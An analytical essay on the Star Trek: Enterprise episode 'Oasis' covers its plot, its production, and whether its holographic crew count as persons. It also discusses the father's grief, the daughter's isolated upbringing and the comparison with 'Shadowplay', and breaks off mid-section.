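# "Oasis" (Star Trek: Enterprise, 2002): a dead crew kept as holograms

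## What happens in "Oasis" and how it was made

"Oasis" is the twentieth episode of the American science-fiction television series *Star Trek: Enterprise*. The network UPN first broadcast it on 3 April 2002. The crew of a human starship go to strip a wreck for parts and find a whole crew living inside, all but two of whom are holograms. Ezral, the wrecked ship's engineer, and his small daughter, Liana, survived a crash 22 years earlier. He later recreated the dead crew, including his wife, so that Liana would have a family.

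*Enterprise*, which ran from 2001 to 2005, is a prequel set in the 22nd century, about a hundred years before the original *Star Trek*, according to Tropedia's *Star Trek*, a fan-written guide to the series. Humans have only just built a ship fast enough to explore other stars in earnest. Jonathan Archer is its captain, Charles "Trip" Tucker is its chief engineer, and Malcolm Reed handles weapons and tactics. T'Pol, the science officer, is a Vulcan, one of a more advanced people who pride themselves on logic. She first came aboard to supervise the inexperienced humans, according to Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Enterprise (ENT) Season 1 Reviews*.

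In *Star Trek*, a hologram is a computer-controlled projection that can look, talk and act like a person and can handle objects, so a holographic guard can hold a real prisoner. Holograms are common in series set later in the franchise's history. In Reactor's *Star Trek* (2022), a recap of "Oasis", Keith R.A. DeCandido mentions the holographic doctor of *Star Trek: Voyager*. Another review at Reactor describes an episode of *The Next Generation* in which a crewman asks the holodeck, a room for simulations, for an opponent who could challenge the android Data, and it creates a sentient Professor Moriarty. Archer's crew have no such technology and have encountered it only once, in the earlier episode "Unexpected", on the ship of an alien people called the Xyrillians. Tucker came back from that visit pregnant, and T'Pol keeps reminding him of it.

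### The plot

The fan archive TrekCore reprints StarTrek.com's official synopsis as *Episode Synopsis*, and ScoopMe!'s *Enterprise 0120* (2002), a review from the day of the broadcast, recounts the story scene by scene. It begins with Archer, Tucker and T'Pol hosting a trader named D'Marr at dinner because Enterprise needs material for repairs. D'Marr deals in exotic goods and has nothing suitable, but in exchange for a few kilograms of coffee he tells them where to find a crashed ship that nobody has salvaged. He says it is haunted. When they ask why he did not strip it himself, he replies, "The crew objected," a line quoted in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2015). Archer points out that D'Marr had reported no life signs. D'Marr agrees that nothing there was alive, and both statements turn out to be literally true.

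Archer takes Tucker, T'Pol and the helmsman, Travis Mayweather, down to investigate. Their scanners detect no one. Mayweather is uneasy, and wonders why a man in such a hurry to get away stopped to close the hatch. In the engine room, where nothing is beyond repair, T'Pol sees a figure's reflection, but the figure is gone when she turns round. She and Tucker follow it to a dead end, where Tucker cuts through the bulkhead with his pistol. Behind it they find the oasis of the title, a lush indoor garden called the "airponics" bay that supplies the ship with food. A dampening field had hidden it from their sensors. A young woman runs from them through the plants. They chase her into a cargo bay, where they find eighteen people pointing weapons at them.

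These are the Kantare. Their captain, Kuulan, claims that unknown raiders attacked their supply ship nearly three years ago and forced it down. He says the crew sent no distress call in case the raiders heard it, and that they have hidden behind the dampening field ever since. Archer offers to take them home, but they decline because it is too far away. Tucker thinks he can get the ship flying again, and after some hesitation Kuulan lets him try.

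The young woman, Liana, first speaks to Tucker to warn him that he is about to damage a power bypass. From then on she helps him in the engine room, curious about him and Earth but evasive about everything else. Her mother, Maya, keeps pulling her away. Kuulan then asks Tucker to repair the ship's computer core as well, because it is starting to degrade. Tucker can do this because he worked on a similar machine among the Xyrillians, which DeCandido counts as the first hint that there are holograms aboard. Kuulan later turns out to have been asking on his own behalf too, since he is a hologram run by that computer.

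The job requires equipment from Enterprise, and Tucker invites Liana to help him fetch it. Ezral at first forbids the trip but relents when she promises to say nothing.

While Tucker shows her the ship and introduces her to ice cream, Reed studies the wreck. He finds damage from the impact but no sign of weapons fire, which casts doubt on the story that raiders shot the ship down. Archer is still inclined to make excuses for his new acquaintances.

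The garden is also suspicious, because it is not big enough to feed everyone who lives around it. The Kantare may have a hidden store of food, or most of them may not eat, though nobody on Enterprise draws that second conclusion yet.

Archer and Mayweather had taken a data module from the wreck before they met anyone, and Hoshi Sato, Enterprise's linguist, decrypts and translates it. Its records show that an internal malfunction brought the ship down almost 22 years earlier. Scans of the wreck also date the crash to that time.

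The evidence so far fits living castaways who are hiding something. The Kantare had also launched escape pods, and one is still in orbit. Archer brings it aboard over the objections of the ship's doctor, Phlox, who does not like disturbing a grave. Inside is the dried-out corpse of Shilat, whom Tucker had seen alive on the surface about an hour earlier.

Tucker confronts Liana, who will confirm nothing and asks to go home. On the planet, T'Pol has found the truth in the ship's computer, but the Kantare seized her before she could report it. When the others bring Liana back, armed Kantare surround them, order Archer and Reed to leave, and keep Tucker and T'Pol until the repairs are complete. Shilat holds Tucker at gunpoint while he works, and Tucker asks how a dead man can be guarding him. Liana comes in, orders Shilat out of the room and tells Tucker everything.

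Archer reasons that a field that blocks Enterprise's sensors should also stop the Kantare from seeing out, and he returns with Reed, Mayweather and a security team. The team's shots pass straight through the Kantare, who appear and vanish at will. The Kantare's weapons do work, and one of them stuns Reed from behind. Tucker persuades Liana to stop the fight. In the official synopsis, she starts removing data chips from a console, and the Kantare disappear one by one until only she and her father remain.

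Ezral confesses, and Tucker and Archer press him to consider whether this life is enough for his daughter, Liana. Later he visits Archer on Enterprise and asks for help taking her home. Tucker and Liana kiss goodbye, and he gives her a protein resequencer so she can keep having ice cream.

### Where accounts of the ending differ

DeCandido writes that Tucker disables the holograms once he knows the secret. In the official synopsis, ScoopMe! and the Kantare entry in Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia, Liana does it. DeCandido may have confused Tucker persuading Liana with Tucker shutting the holograms off. The summaries alone cannot settle the matter, but Liana is much more likely. This changes the scene because one of the holograms she switches off is her mother.

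The sources disagree about who finishes the repairs. In the official synopsis, Tucker completes them. In ScoopMe!'s account, Ezral needs only a small amount of supplies from Archer, and the holograms can do the rest. DeCandido says the same, and Memory Alpha's Kantare entry also has the holographic crew getting the ship into working order. ScoopMe! gets another detail wrong, naming Reed instead of Tucker as the person who gives Liana her tour. Still, three accounts agree on the holographic crew, and two of them mention Ezral's request for supplies, so this version is more likely, though unproven. Tucker had already done much of the work by then, which might explain the synopsis. If the holograms did finish the job, then someone put their chips back, and Liana had shut them down in the cargo ship in a way that she or her father could reverse.

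The sources also differ on whether Ezral and his daughter Liana actually leave. In Memory Alpha's entry on Ezral, the two take off and return to their homeworld. In its Kantare entry, Liana only plans to leave once the ship is ready, and ScoopMe!'s account stops at the goodbyes. At the end of the episode, they probably intend to go home but have not yet left.

### The dates of the crash

Memory Alpha's Kantare entry dates the crash to 2129, the creation of the holographic crew to 2131 and the arrival of Enterprise to 2151. An ion storm overloaded the conduits that carry plasma through the Kantare ship. Ezral left his post in engineering to save Liana, who was in the family's quarters near the bottom of the ship and would have died there when it hit the ground. An explosion instantly killed half the crew, including Maya. Shilat and others reached the escape pods, but only Ezral and Liana survived.

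Tucker guesses that Liana was five or six at the time, which would make her 27 or 28 when he meets her. The date of 2131 conflicts slightly with the official synopsis, in which Ezral spends years trying to repair the ship and watching his daughter grow before he turns to holograms. But Ezral supports the early date in a line quoted by the m0vie blog, where he calls the holograms "our family for over twenty years". The crash happened not quite 22 years earlier, so he and Liana were alone for less than two years, and she would have been seven or eight at most when a copy of her mother appeared.

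### Writing, casting and broadcast

Stephen Beck wrote the teleplay from a story by Beck and the series creators, Rick Berman and Brannon Braga. Beck was the show's executive story editor, and "Oasis" was Beck's second script for it, after "Cold Front", as *Extensive 'Oasis' Plot Summary* (Lisa, 2002) reported some two months before the broadcast. The director was Jim Charleston, who had directed for the police drama *The District*.

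*Star Trek* viewers already knew René Auberjonois, who plays Ezral, as Odo, the security chief in *Deep Space Nine*. He told Michelle Erica Green, in *Rene Auberjonois* (2002), that the producers were discussing what the engineer should be like when somebody said he should be "sort of like Rene", meaning the actor and not Odo. Berman suggested that they try to get him. Auberjonois worked on the old *Voyager* soundstages with many of the same crew, and he thought he recognised the script, since *Deep Space Nine* had told a very similar story in "Shadowplay". Memory Alpha's entry on Ezral quotes him as saying that, when he saw the episode, he had forgotten he was "hardly in it until the very end".

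Green also asked Auberjonois what his character was called, because the official website disagreed with people who claimed to have the shooting script. Auberjonois thought it was "Elcazar" but was not sure. When Green mentioned the website's version, "Ezral", he supposed that the producers might have changed the name, which would have been easy because he did not think anyone said it on screen. His uncertain memory is weak evidence of a change, but it is the interview's only source for "Elcazar". The cast list in TrekCore's *Episode Credits* has Ezral. According to Memory Alpha, the species name "Kantare" comes from the final draft of the script and from StarTrek.com, and nobody names the species in the episode.

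Annie Wersching, who had acted only in the theatre, made her screen debut as Liana. Twenty years later she returned to the franchise as the Borg Queen in *Star Trek: Picard*. Claudette Sutherland plays Maya, and Rudolph Willrich plays Kuulan. Tom Bergeron, better known as the host of the game show *Hollywood Squares*, plays D'Marr. Donald Sage Mackay is uncredited as Shilat, the guard whose corpse reveals the secret.

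Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, estimated that the first broadcast averaged 5.6 million viewers. UPN repeated the episode on 14 August 2002, according to TrekToday's *Oasis*.

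## The holographic crew as simulated persons

Archer's officers treat the holograms as ordinary castaways for most of the episode. They eventually learn the truth from a corpse, some old records and the ship's computer, not from anything in the holograms' conversation. The holograms are simulated persons, meaning programs that behave like people whether or not they have experiences. Theme Ontology, an online catalogue of themes in fiction, lists "virtual person" as the episode's central theme. It is harder to say whether the holograms also have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. The question never comes up in the script, though the script contains some relevant evidence.

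### What the crew can do and what they depend on

Kuulan behaves like a captain. At the first meeting he does most of the talking while Ezral stays in the background, as the m0vie blog points out. Kuulan also negotiates over the repairs.

Maya behaves like a worried mother. She drags Liana away from Tucker and objects to the visit to Enterprise. ScoopMe! describes a scene in which Liana complains to Maya that she is tired of hearing that her father is doing it all for her. The two seem to be alone in that scene, and if so, Maya's behaviour would be more than a show for visitors.

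Shilat guards Tucker, and others seize T'Pol. According to Lisa's summary, they do this to keep the secret from getting out. To take hostages sensibly, the holographic crew must understand what T'Pol has learned and what Archer would do to get her back, unless Ezral has worked that out for them.

The holographic crew depends on a machine. Shots pass through the Kantare, and they "shimmer out of existence", in the words of the official synopsis, as Liana pulls the datachips. They vanish one at a time, so each character probably has its own chip or set of chips, although a single program playing every part could also lose its parts one by one. Without Tucker's work on the failing computer, the whole crew might have broken down. Memory Alpha's *Unnamed holograms* describes a similar breakdown in a later series, *Star Trek: Discovery*, where the holograms that taught and kept company with a castaway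 named Su'Kal became unstable and some eventually stopped working.

The crew's dependence on the computer shows that their bodies are projections and that any thinking they do happens in the computer. It does not show that they don't think, since a human mind also depends on a brain and stops within seconds when the brain loses its blood supply. A shot through the chest does not harm a hologram because the vulnerable part is the console. The scans that found nobody aboard do not rule out thinking either, because the scanners detect biological life.

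### Whose goals they pursue

The Kantare clearly pursue goals in the sense that they change tactics when blocked. They lie first, take hostages when the lie fails, and fight when Archer comes back. It is less clear whether any of these goals are their own or whether they are carrying out Ezral's program. The best evidence of their own goals would be a hologram who wants something Ezral does not, but nearly everything the crew do suits him. He wants the secret kept and his daughter at home. When the captive Tucker tries to talk to him about Liana's future, Ezral only wants the computer relays fixed, which Kuulan had also asked for.

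Maya comes closest to an exception. Both parents object to Liana's trip, and Ezral relents. In DeCandido's recap, Liana goes despite the objections, and nothing suggests that Maya changed her mind. If she still disapproved after Ezral had given in, she briefly held a view that he had dropped. But this is weak evidence, because a program written to act like a protective mother would do the same.

Shilat's behaviour points more strongly the other way. When Liana orders him out of the room, he leaves his prisoner alone with the person most likely to reveal the crew's secret. A guard who cared about the secret for his own reasons should have hesitated. Shilat looks more like a program that obeys its owner's family, although a human guard might also have obeyed the chief engineer's daughter.

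The holograms do not obey Liana in everything. When they march Tucker off to work, she protests to her father, Ezral. Green, in a review for TrekToday, suspected that Ezral takes orders from the replica of his captain, Kuulan. Ezral may well have played along with Kuulan in daily life, but in a crisis Liana evidently thinks the decision is her father's and not the captain's.

A 2018 discussion of the episode on MetaFilter's FanFare describes a longer version of the first meeting, available on the DVD. In it, T'Pol asks the armed crew whether the ship is theirs and whether they can understand her, and nobody answers. They lower their weapons only after Tucker admits that he and T'Pol had thought the ship was empty except for ghosts. The silence could mean that the programs were waiting for Ezral to give them a lead, but frightened people might also say nothing. The scene is also weak evidence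 because the producers cut it.

The crew seem to serve Ezral's purposes, with some freedom in how they do so. Serving his purposes would not by itself deprive them of moral status. Human parents do not choose to love their children, but the love is still theirs. If Maya's replica cared about Liana, it would matter little that Ezral had made her that way. It matters more whether she feels care for anything at all.

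### Whether they experience anything

*Star Trek* has many holograms that look and talk like people but have no inner life. Memory Alpha's list includes a weapons salesman in "The Arsenal of Freedom", from *The Next Generation*. The crew take him for a real man, but he is a recorded sales pitch. In *Voyager*'s "Nemesis", simulated villagers care for the officer Chakotay, but none of them remembers him when he returns to the settlement. In "Flesh and Blood", also from *Voyager*, a rebel hologram named Iden frees three holographic labourers and hopes they will join him, but they turn out not to be sentient. The first only asks for input, and Iden cannot improve them.

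The franchise treats the holographic doctor of *Voyager* as a person. Being a hologram therefore doesn't settle whether a character is a person, and a viewer has to consider the particular program.

Ezral's crew do far better than the labourers. They keep up a false story under questioning and respond to events nobody could have scripted. They have also kept two people company for about twenty years, a much longer test than Chakotay's stay in the village. But this is all behaviour, and Ezral built them to behave like people. T'Pol learns from the computer what they are, but no one asks whether they feel anything.

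A week after the broadcast, *'Oasis' Pronounced 'Predictable' By Critics* (Caillan, 2002) quoted a reviewer known as monkee, who asked, "How sentient were the holograms?" Fans generally use "sentient" for a being that is aware of itself and has experiences. Monkee also wondered whether the holograms ran constantly, "sleeping, working, playing, and eating holographic food", and would have preferred an episode about that to a mystery with an obvious answer.

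The episode gives a few clues about how long the holograms run. The figure that T'Pol glimpses in the engine room vanishes when she turns, so it was probably a hologram, already active before the visitors had met the crew. The trader D'Marr had also encountered them. On both occasions, though, strangers were aboard, and an alarm could have started the program. The undersized garden doesn't settle the question, since holograms would need no real food however long they ran each day.

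The answer to Monkee's second question affects the answer to the first. If the holograms had experiences and ran continuously, Maya had twenty years of unbroken life with her family. If Ezral ran them only when he or Liana wanted company, her life was intermittent and being switched off was routine.

In 2022, commenters on DeCandido's recap argued about whether the Kantare holograms were sentient. ChristopherLBennett wrote that they "seem sentient" and asked why the Federation, the interstellar union that humans later help to found, needed another two centuries to produce sentient holograms of its own. Another reader, navibc31, did not see how anyone had made "the leap to sentience". Most holograms in *Star Trek* are not sentient, navibc31 argued, but they can still appear real over a long acquaintance because adaptive algorithms keep their speech and actions from seeming scripted. Bennett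 allowed that navibc31 might be right about the Kantare crew, but still held that with technology this advanced, sentient holograms should not have been 200 years away.

Neither of them pointed to a scene that would decide the matter, and there may not be one. Another of Bennett's comments supports navibc31's side. Bennett argued that Ezral, a practical engineer working in a wrecked ship, could not have invented a whole technology and must have adapted what his people already had. If so, the crew are probably a skilled use of ordinary Kantare holograms, and there is less reason to suppose that Ezral created new minds by accident. It is unclear how capable ordinary Kantare holograms were. Memory Alpha's *Kantare* describes a culture that used them for entertainment and companionship, but that seems a lot to infer from one shipwreck.

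Navibc31's explanation is simpler, since an adaptive program would account for everything the crew do. But it would also account for everything the doctor on *Voyager* does, and navibc31 accepts the doctor as an exception. Anyone who considers only one of two holograms sentient when both show the same kind of behaviour needs some further difference between them. Navibc31 saw this problem and blamed the franchise, which counts small repair robots called exocomps as sentient but not Flotter, a hologram made for children. "Oasis" gives no further difference between the crew and the doctor, so whether the crew are sentient remains open.

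### Shilat's corpse and Shilat's replica

The episode provides much better evidence on a separate question, whether a replica is the person it copies. Tucker raises the question with Liana while Shilat is guarding him: "Maybe you can tell me how I'm being guarded by a dead man."

Shilat died, and the guard is a separate replica of him. Shilat's corpse, recovered from the escape pod, is aboard Enterprise while the replica stands over Tucker with a weapon. The likeness is close enough that Tucker, having met the replica, could recognise the dried-out body. This suggests that Ezral copied Shilat as he was at the time of the crash and did not age the replica much afterwards.

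On a view that goes back to the philosopher John Locke, a person continues wherever their memories and consciousness continue, so a mind could survive being moved from a brain to a computer. A hologram made by scanning a living brain might therefore be the same person as the original. The view gives little support for saying this of Shilat's hologram. Ezral's ship was broken, so he couldn't reach Shilat's brain in orbit, and none of the synopses mentions a recording of anyone's mind. Ezral most likely worked from the ship's records and his own memory, in which case the hologram reproduces Shilat as Ezral knew him and lacks anything Shilat kept to himself.

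The same reasoning applies to Maya. A husband knows more about his wife than about a shipmate, so her replica may be a better likeness than the others, but it is still a likeness. If Ezral had copied her chips and run two Mayas at once, they could not both have been the woman he married, and neither would have had a better claim to being her.

The replica might fairly be called Liana's mother in one sense. It spent about twenty years with her, compared with the original Maya's five or six, so for most of Liana's life the hologram was the one who scolded her and worried about her. The replica continued Maya's role in the family, but that doesn't bring back or benefit the woman who died.

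The hologram is not the woman she replicates, but that does not settle her moral status, just as no one disregards an identical twin because she is not her sister. If the hologram has experiences, she is a new person, about twenty years old, with a dead woman's face and name.

### "They were holograms"

The script comes closest to addressing whether the holograms were people in a short exchange that the m0vie blog quotes. After the crew have disappeared, Tucker says, "They were holograms." Ezral answers, "They were our friends, our family for over twenty years."

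Tucker's remark is true, but to end the argument, as he intends, it needs a further premise: that a hologram can't be a friend or a relative because there is nobody there to be one. That premise may be correct, but it is the point in dispute, and Tucker offers no support for it. He has known about the holograms for a few hours at most, and his only other experience with the technology was on the Xyrillian ship.

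Ezral's reply is no better as an argument for the crew's moral status. It shows that he was attached to them, but people become attached to many things that feel nothing. A little later he tells Archer that the wreck may look like "nothing more than spare parts" but "to me it's home". He is again correcting an outsider out of affection, and his affection for the ship is no reason to think it has interests.

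Ezral has watched the crew for two decades and Tucker has not, so his view of them should carry some weight, but he also wrote the behaviour he was watching. Earlier he tells Tucker, "I've made all the friends I need," which DeCandido notes is more literal than Tucker realises. Ezral can learn little from his wife's fondness for him because he programmed it. He never says that the crew feel anything. In his closing speech he weighs his own comfort and fear of change against what Liana deserves, and he does not mention what leaving would mean for Maya or Kuulan.

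### What the script leaves unasked

No one asks whether Liana harmed the holograms by switching them off. If they have no experiences, she did not harm them, and only she and her father lost anything. If they do have experiences, the answer depends largely on whether they come back. A shutdown that preserves their memories would be something like giving a general anaesthetic without consent to people who were holding hostages and had just stunned Reed, which seems easy to defend. A permanent shutdown would be much closer to killing them, including the woman who brought Liana up.

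Ezral's plan suggests that the holographic crew come back, at least for a while, because he tells Archer that they can finish the repairs. If they have interests of their own, he is proposing to wake them to work on a departure that nobody has consulted them about.

Their fate after that is unknown. Memory Alpha's *Ezral*, which follows father and daughter home, does not mention the crew. They could go too, since they run on the ship's computer and the ship is leaving. Green imagined father and daughter going back to their old life "with their holograms returned". ED, one of DeCandido's readers, speculated that the pair might have reached home and refused to let anyone take the ship apart, to keep the holographic family intact. If the crew went with them, the families of the dead would have met replicas of people they had lost 22 years before, and Ezral would have had to decide whether to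 leave the replicas running.

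## Ezral's grief and Liana's upbringing

Ezral and Liana both spent about twenty years living among the holograms. Ezral chose that life after losing his wife and his colleagues, but Liana was a small child and had no say in it.

### The confession

Ezral explains himself only after Liana has shut the crew down. During the ion storm, his job as chief engineer was to repair the injectors. According to ScoopMe!, leaking plasma was weakening the hull, so the captain needed to make an emergency landing. In Memory Alpha's account, Ezral reasoned that his team might manage the repairs without him, but that Liana would certainly die. He went to her, and the fatal explosion followed.

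Ezral's choice was reasonable given what he knew. He weighed a certain death against a danger that other trained people were there to handle, and most parents would have done the same. But he judges himself by the result. "They're all dead. Apparently, I didn't do enough," he says, in a line that one of DeCandido's readers quotes.

It is unclear whether Ezral could have prevented the explosion by staying at his post, or even where on the ship it happened. If it was in engineering, he might have died there, and Liana would have died soon afterwards. He has even less reason to blame himself for the deaths in the escape pods, since their cause is unclear. The same reader criticizes the plot for never explaining why the people who got away in the pods died while the child in the most dangerous part of the ship lived.

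After the crash, Ezral tried to repair the ship, and he created the holographic crew only when he had failed. He could perhaps have built a distress beacon, but ScoopMe!'s reviewer thinks he was wise not to, since the warlike Klingons might have answered it and killed or enslaved him and Liana. They had no way home then, so creating the holograms did not keep Liana from anything. Enterprise's arrival gave them a way home, and he needed a new reason to stay.

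### Why he made the crew and why he kept them

Ezral says that Liana needed a family, and that he did all he could "to make it like it was, for her", in a line quoted on the m0vie blog. She did need one, since she was a child alone in a wreck with one grieving adult. But "like it was" describes his past better than hers. She was so young when the ship crashed that she can't have remembered much of life aboard. He also copied his own shipmates, and none of the synopses mentions a hologram of another child.

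Ezral was lonely too, and the dialogue supports this almost as well. When he calls the crew "our friends, our family", he includes himself. He tells Archer, "I am happy here. Comfortable." The best evidence is that he kept the crew going after Liana had grown up. If he had wanted a family only for a child's sake, he would have welcomed a way home, but he tries to stop her from even visiting another ship. One of DeCandido's readers thought Tucker's arguments for leaving were so good that Ezral's vehement opposition made no sense. It makes more sense if Ezral was trying to keep the crew's companionship for himself as well as for her.

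The evidence that Ezral made the holograms out of guilt is weaker. Memory Alpha lists easing his guilt among his reasons, and DeCandido thinks guilt keeps him in hiding. Ezral clearly feels guilty, but he never gives this as a reason for making the holograms in the lines that reviewers quote. Green finds it creepy that he has looked his supposed victims in the eye for two decades despite his guilt. Perhaps he could bear it because the replicas treated him as a husband and colleague and, as far as anyone describes, never reproached him.

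When Ezral finally tells Archer why he stayed, he talks about comfort and fear of change and does not mention the accident. Guilt might plausibly also explain it, since at home he would have to tell the families of the dead that he had left his post.

Ezral probably made the crew mainly for Liana, but came to keep them more and more for his own sake, perhaps without noticing the change. Auberjonois, who played him, told Green that Ezral was "just misdirected" and was trying to protect his daughter from the outside world, "from the men!"

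### What Liana knows

Liana knows that the crew are holograms and keeps it secret. She asks Tucker about Earth and the women there, but avoids his questions about her own people. Even after he has seen Shilat's corpse, she admits nothing until she is back on the planet.

The episode never establishes when Liana learned that the crew were holograms. The reviewer monkee, whom Caillan quotes, listed this among the things she would rather have watched than the mystery. Liana most likely knew from the start. She had lived alone with her father between the crash and his creation of the holograms, and she was old enough to notice when the whole crew came back, including her dead mother. Ezral could have told her a comforting story at first, but she would have outgrown it. ScoopMe!'s reviewer says in Ezral's defence that he never lied to her. That is probably true about the holograms, although he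 expected her to lie to everyone else.

In Green's paraphrase, Liana says that a person can tell a lie so many times that it becomes the truth. Green suspects that the lie is Liana's daily pretence of being happy. It could also be the story about the raiders, but Green points out that Liana can't have told it often with so few visitors.

Another possibility is that Liana means the family itself. Every time she called the hologram her mother, she was saying something she knew to be false, even when there were no visitors to hear it. This reading also explains how the lie could partly come true. Repetition could not bring Maya back, but after twenty years of being scolded and looked after by the replica, Liana did have a relationship with it, at least on her side. Green's reading is also possible, and Liana might not have been able to separate the two, since doubting that the family was real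 would also have given her reason to doubt that she was happy in it.

Liana's upbringing succeeded in some ways. She had food, safety and company, and she learned enough engineering to correct Tucker's work. ScoopMe!'s reviewer credits Ezral with providing "a sense of community and socialization", and she gets on easily with the first strangers she is allowed to know. But Tucker at first thinks she is mute, and she watches him eat so closely that he asks why it feels like "feeding time at the zoo", a line quoted on MetaFilter's FanFare.

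Liana most lacks someone independent of her father. When she is tired of hearing that he does everything for her, she complains to Maya, a hologram he programmed. Even if Maya's replica has feelings, it is a poor confidante for a daughter who wants to disagree with him. Before Tucker arrives, Liana may never have had a long conversation with anyone except her father and his holograms.

Green thinks this has damaged her, perhaps beyond repair. She sees "utter passivity" in Liana while Tucker pleads for her freedom, and says it doesn't occur to Liana to resent her father. Liana's complaint to Maya suggests at least some resentment. She also protests when the crew take Tucker away, tells him a secret she has kept all her life, and shuts down her whole family to stop a fight. ScoopMe!'s reviewer describes her as loyal to her father until loyalty clashed with morality, "and morality won out".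 This fits her actions better than Green's description, though Green is right that she says little when the men discuss her future.

### "She deserves more"

Tucker argues to Ezral that Liana can now go home and that she deserves more than life in a wreck. Ezral replies that he did everything for her, but this doesn't address Tucker's concern about the years ahead. Tucker then asks what Ezral would do if she got hurt: "Program a… holographic doctor?"

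The jibe is partly a joke for the audience, who know that *Voyager* has a competent holographic doctor. Taken literally, it is a poor argument, since a hologram with the right knowledge and medicines could treat Liana perfectly well. Ezral would have trouble supplying either, because he is an engineer rather than a physician and his computer was failing until Tucker repaired it.

Ezral's age makes this worry stronger, though Tucker does not raise the point in any of the lines reviewers quote. According to Memory Alpha, the script gives his age as "about sixty". If the Kantare live about as long as humans, Liana will probably outlive her father by decades. She would then be the only living person on the planet, maintaining an old computer so that she had someone to talk to.

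Tucker's remark that the crew "were holograms" makes Liana's isolation seem worse, but his argument would hold even if Kuulan and the others were fully conscious. She would still have spent her life in a wreck with the same small group, with no chance to choose her work, her friends or a partner from a larger world. Tucker could have made the same case to a father who was keeping his daughter among living castaways.

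The argument depends on what Liana wants, but Tucker never asks her. Green dislikes how Tucker talks about her as if she weren't in the room and tells her father to ask her opinion instead of asking her himself. This is a serious fault, because Liana is a grown woman and the two men are deciding where she will live. Her wishes are hard to read. She is eager to visit Enterprise but asks to go back when Tucker confronts her, and in Green's view she repeatedly embraces the only reality she has ever known.

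Even a clear answer from Liana might not have settled the matter. People often learn to want only what they can get, which philosophers call adaptive preference, and she had seen only one other place, for a few hours. But that is a reason to show her more before asking her, not to leave her out of the decision. Going home would also have been easier to reverse than staying. She might come back or settle elsewhere if she hated it there, but if she stayed and later changed her mind, another ship might never come.

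Green also objects that Tucker never acknowledges his own interest in Liana. He is plainly attracted to her, though *enterprise flashback oasis* (2025) describes mostly a "chaste and earnest desire to help" until the kiss. But his advice does not serve the attraction, because he is urging her father to take her to a distant planet where Tucker will probably never see her again.

### Ezral's change of mind

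Ezral relents later, when he visits Archer on Enterprise. He says that being in space again after so long feels strange but good. He tells Archer that he does not want to leave the wreck, but that Tucker "wants me to believe that I'm being selfish". He adds, "Maybe it's time I stopped being so afraid of change," and asks Archer to help him take his daughter home. The m0vie blog quotes the whole speech and calls it surprisingly touching.

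Ezral never quite agrees that he has been selfish. He treats that as Tucker's opinion and admits only to fear, which is easier to confess. But he acts on the criticism by giving up a life he still likes because Liana may need a different one. This is better evidence that he cares about her than anything he says about the past twenty years, when what he did for her also suited him.

Ezral calls the wreck his home, and a moment later he calls the Kantare world home too. Both are true for him, but Liana left that world too young to know it well, and the official synopsis describes the oasis as "the only home she's ever known". Moving to the Kantare world would be more like emigrating for her than going back.

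### A bond with the dead or an avoided loss

Under the theory of continuing bonds, Ezral's relationship with his wife could change after her death without ending. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide*, a systematic review, defines such a bond as an ongoing inner relationship with the dead person. Klass and colleagues used the idea to challenge an older view of mourning as letting go of that relationship, which would imply that Ezral should have let his wife go. *Caregivers' Grief in Acquired Non-death Interpersonal Loss (NoDIL)* traces decades of work based on the older view to Sigmund Freud's 1917 essay "Mourning and Melancholia".

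Most such bonds are ordinary. *Still With Me?*, a study of a questionnaire for measuring them, lists looking at photographs, keeping possessions, telling stories about the dead and sometimes talking to them. Researchers still disagree about whether the bonds are always healthy or can hold a mourner back. According to *Bereaved Individuals Attempts to Explain Their Unexplainable Experiences Related to the Death*, they may help when the mourner has accepted that the loss is permanent and the bond does not cause anxiety.

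Ezral accepts that the crew are dead. He says so outright, and he built the replicas himself, so he knows what they are. But he has arranged his life so that the deaths make little difference to it. A widower who talks to a photograph eventually has to learn to live without his wife. Ezral could put that off for twenty years because his replica of Maya answered him and helped to bring up their daughter.

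His reluctance to leave suggests the same thing. He could remember his wife and friends anywhere, but to live as if they had never died, he needed their replicas running and nobody from home around to contradict him. For most of the episode, he seems to be avoiding his loss more than keeping a bond with the dead. Agreeing to go home is the first sign that he might be able to keep that bond after leaving the wreck.

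Liana's position is different because she remembers little of the original Maya, and the mother she knows is the replica. If the holograms never came back, she would lose that mother just when everyone else thought she had been freed, and she would have pulled the chips herself.

Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, conducted in-depth interviews with 26 mourners who used "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a dead person. The users chose what to tell the program, corrected it over time and filled the gaps from imagination, gradually creating an idealised figure that combined real memories with their own wishes. They valued having a private place to grieve and deal with unresolved feelings. Later, though, new "memories" generated by the program began to blur with real ones. Interviews with 26 users can't show whether deadbots help or harm mourners in general, and Li and Lan call for clinical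 research on the long-term effects.

### Whether the ending is believable

Green, reviewing the episode the day after it aired, found the happy ending impossible to believe, given "the depths of her deprivation and his denial". She expected Liana and Ezral to sink back into their old life once Enterprise had gone. If they didn't, Liana would have to face having been "robbed of her own life", and Ezral the deaths without the illusion that the dead were still with him, both in what Green calls "a world of strangers".

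DeCandido liked the episode much better and praised Auberjonois for a "strong, heartfelt, tragic performance". This is a good reason to believe in Ezral's love for his daughter and his sorrow, but it does little to answer Green, who doubts his recovery rather than his feelings. If anything, a tragic Ezral makes a quick recovery harder to believe. Auberjonois has little time to show one, since Ezral confesses and changes his mind within the last few scenes. A commenter on MetaFilter's FanFare, nubs, thought the episode had not done enough with Ezral's grief and regret, or with how the move would make him confront them.

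Green's prediction that they would stay in the wreck is the weaker part of her objection. Liana would be unlikely to give up the journey so soon after defying her father and the whole crew, especially since, according to the official synopsis, she is looking forward to it. Green is more convincing about what they would face at home. Liana would arrive in her late twenties with no friends there and no experience of living among strangers, and Ezral would have to explain to the families of the dead why he had left engineering.

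## "Shadowplay", older models and the critics

"Oasis" closely follows "Shadowplay", an episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* from February 1994. In both, visitors discover that nearly everyone in a small community is a hologram made by one lonely man. But in "Shadowplay" one visitor argues that the holograms have lives worth saving, and the visitors switch them back on.

### The vanishing villagers

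*Deep Space Nine* is set on a space station about two hundred years after *Enterprise*. In TrekCore's synopsis, Jadzia Dax, the station's science officer, goes to investigate a field of rare particles in a distant part of the galaxy. Odo, the security chief, goes with her. He is a shapeshifter who has never known his parents and hopes to find out where he comes from.

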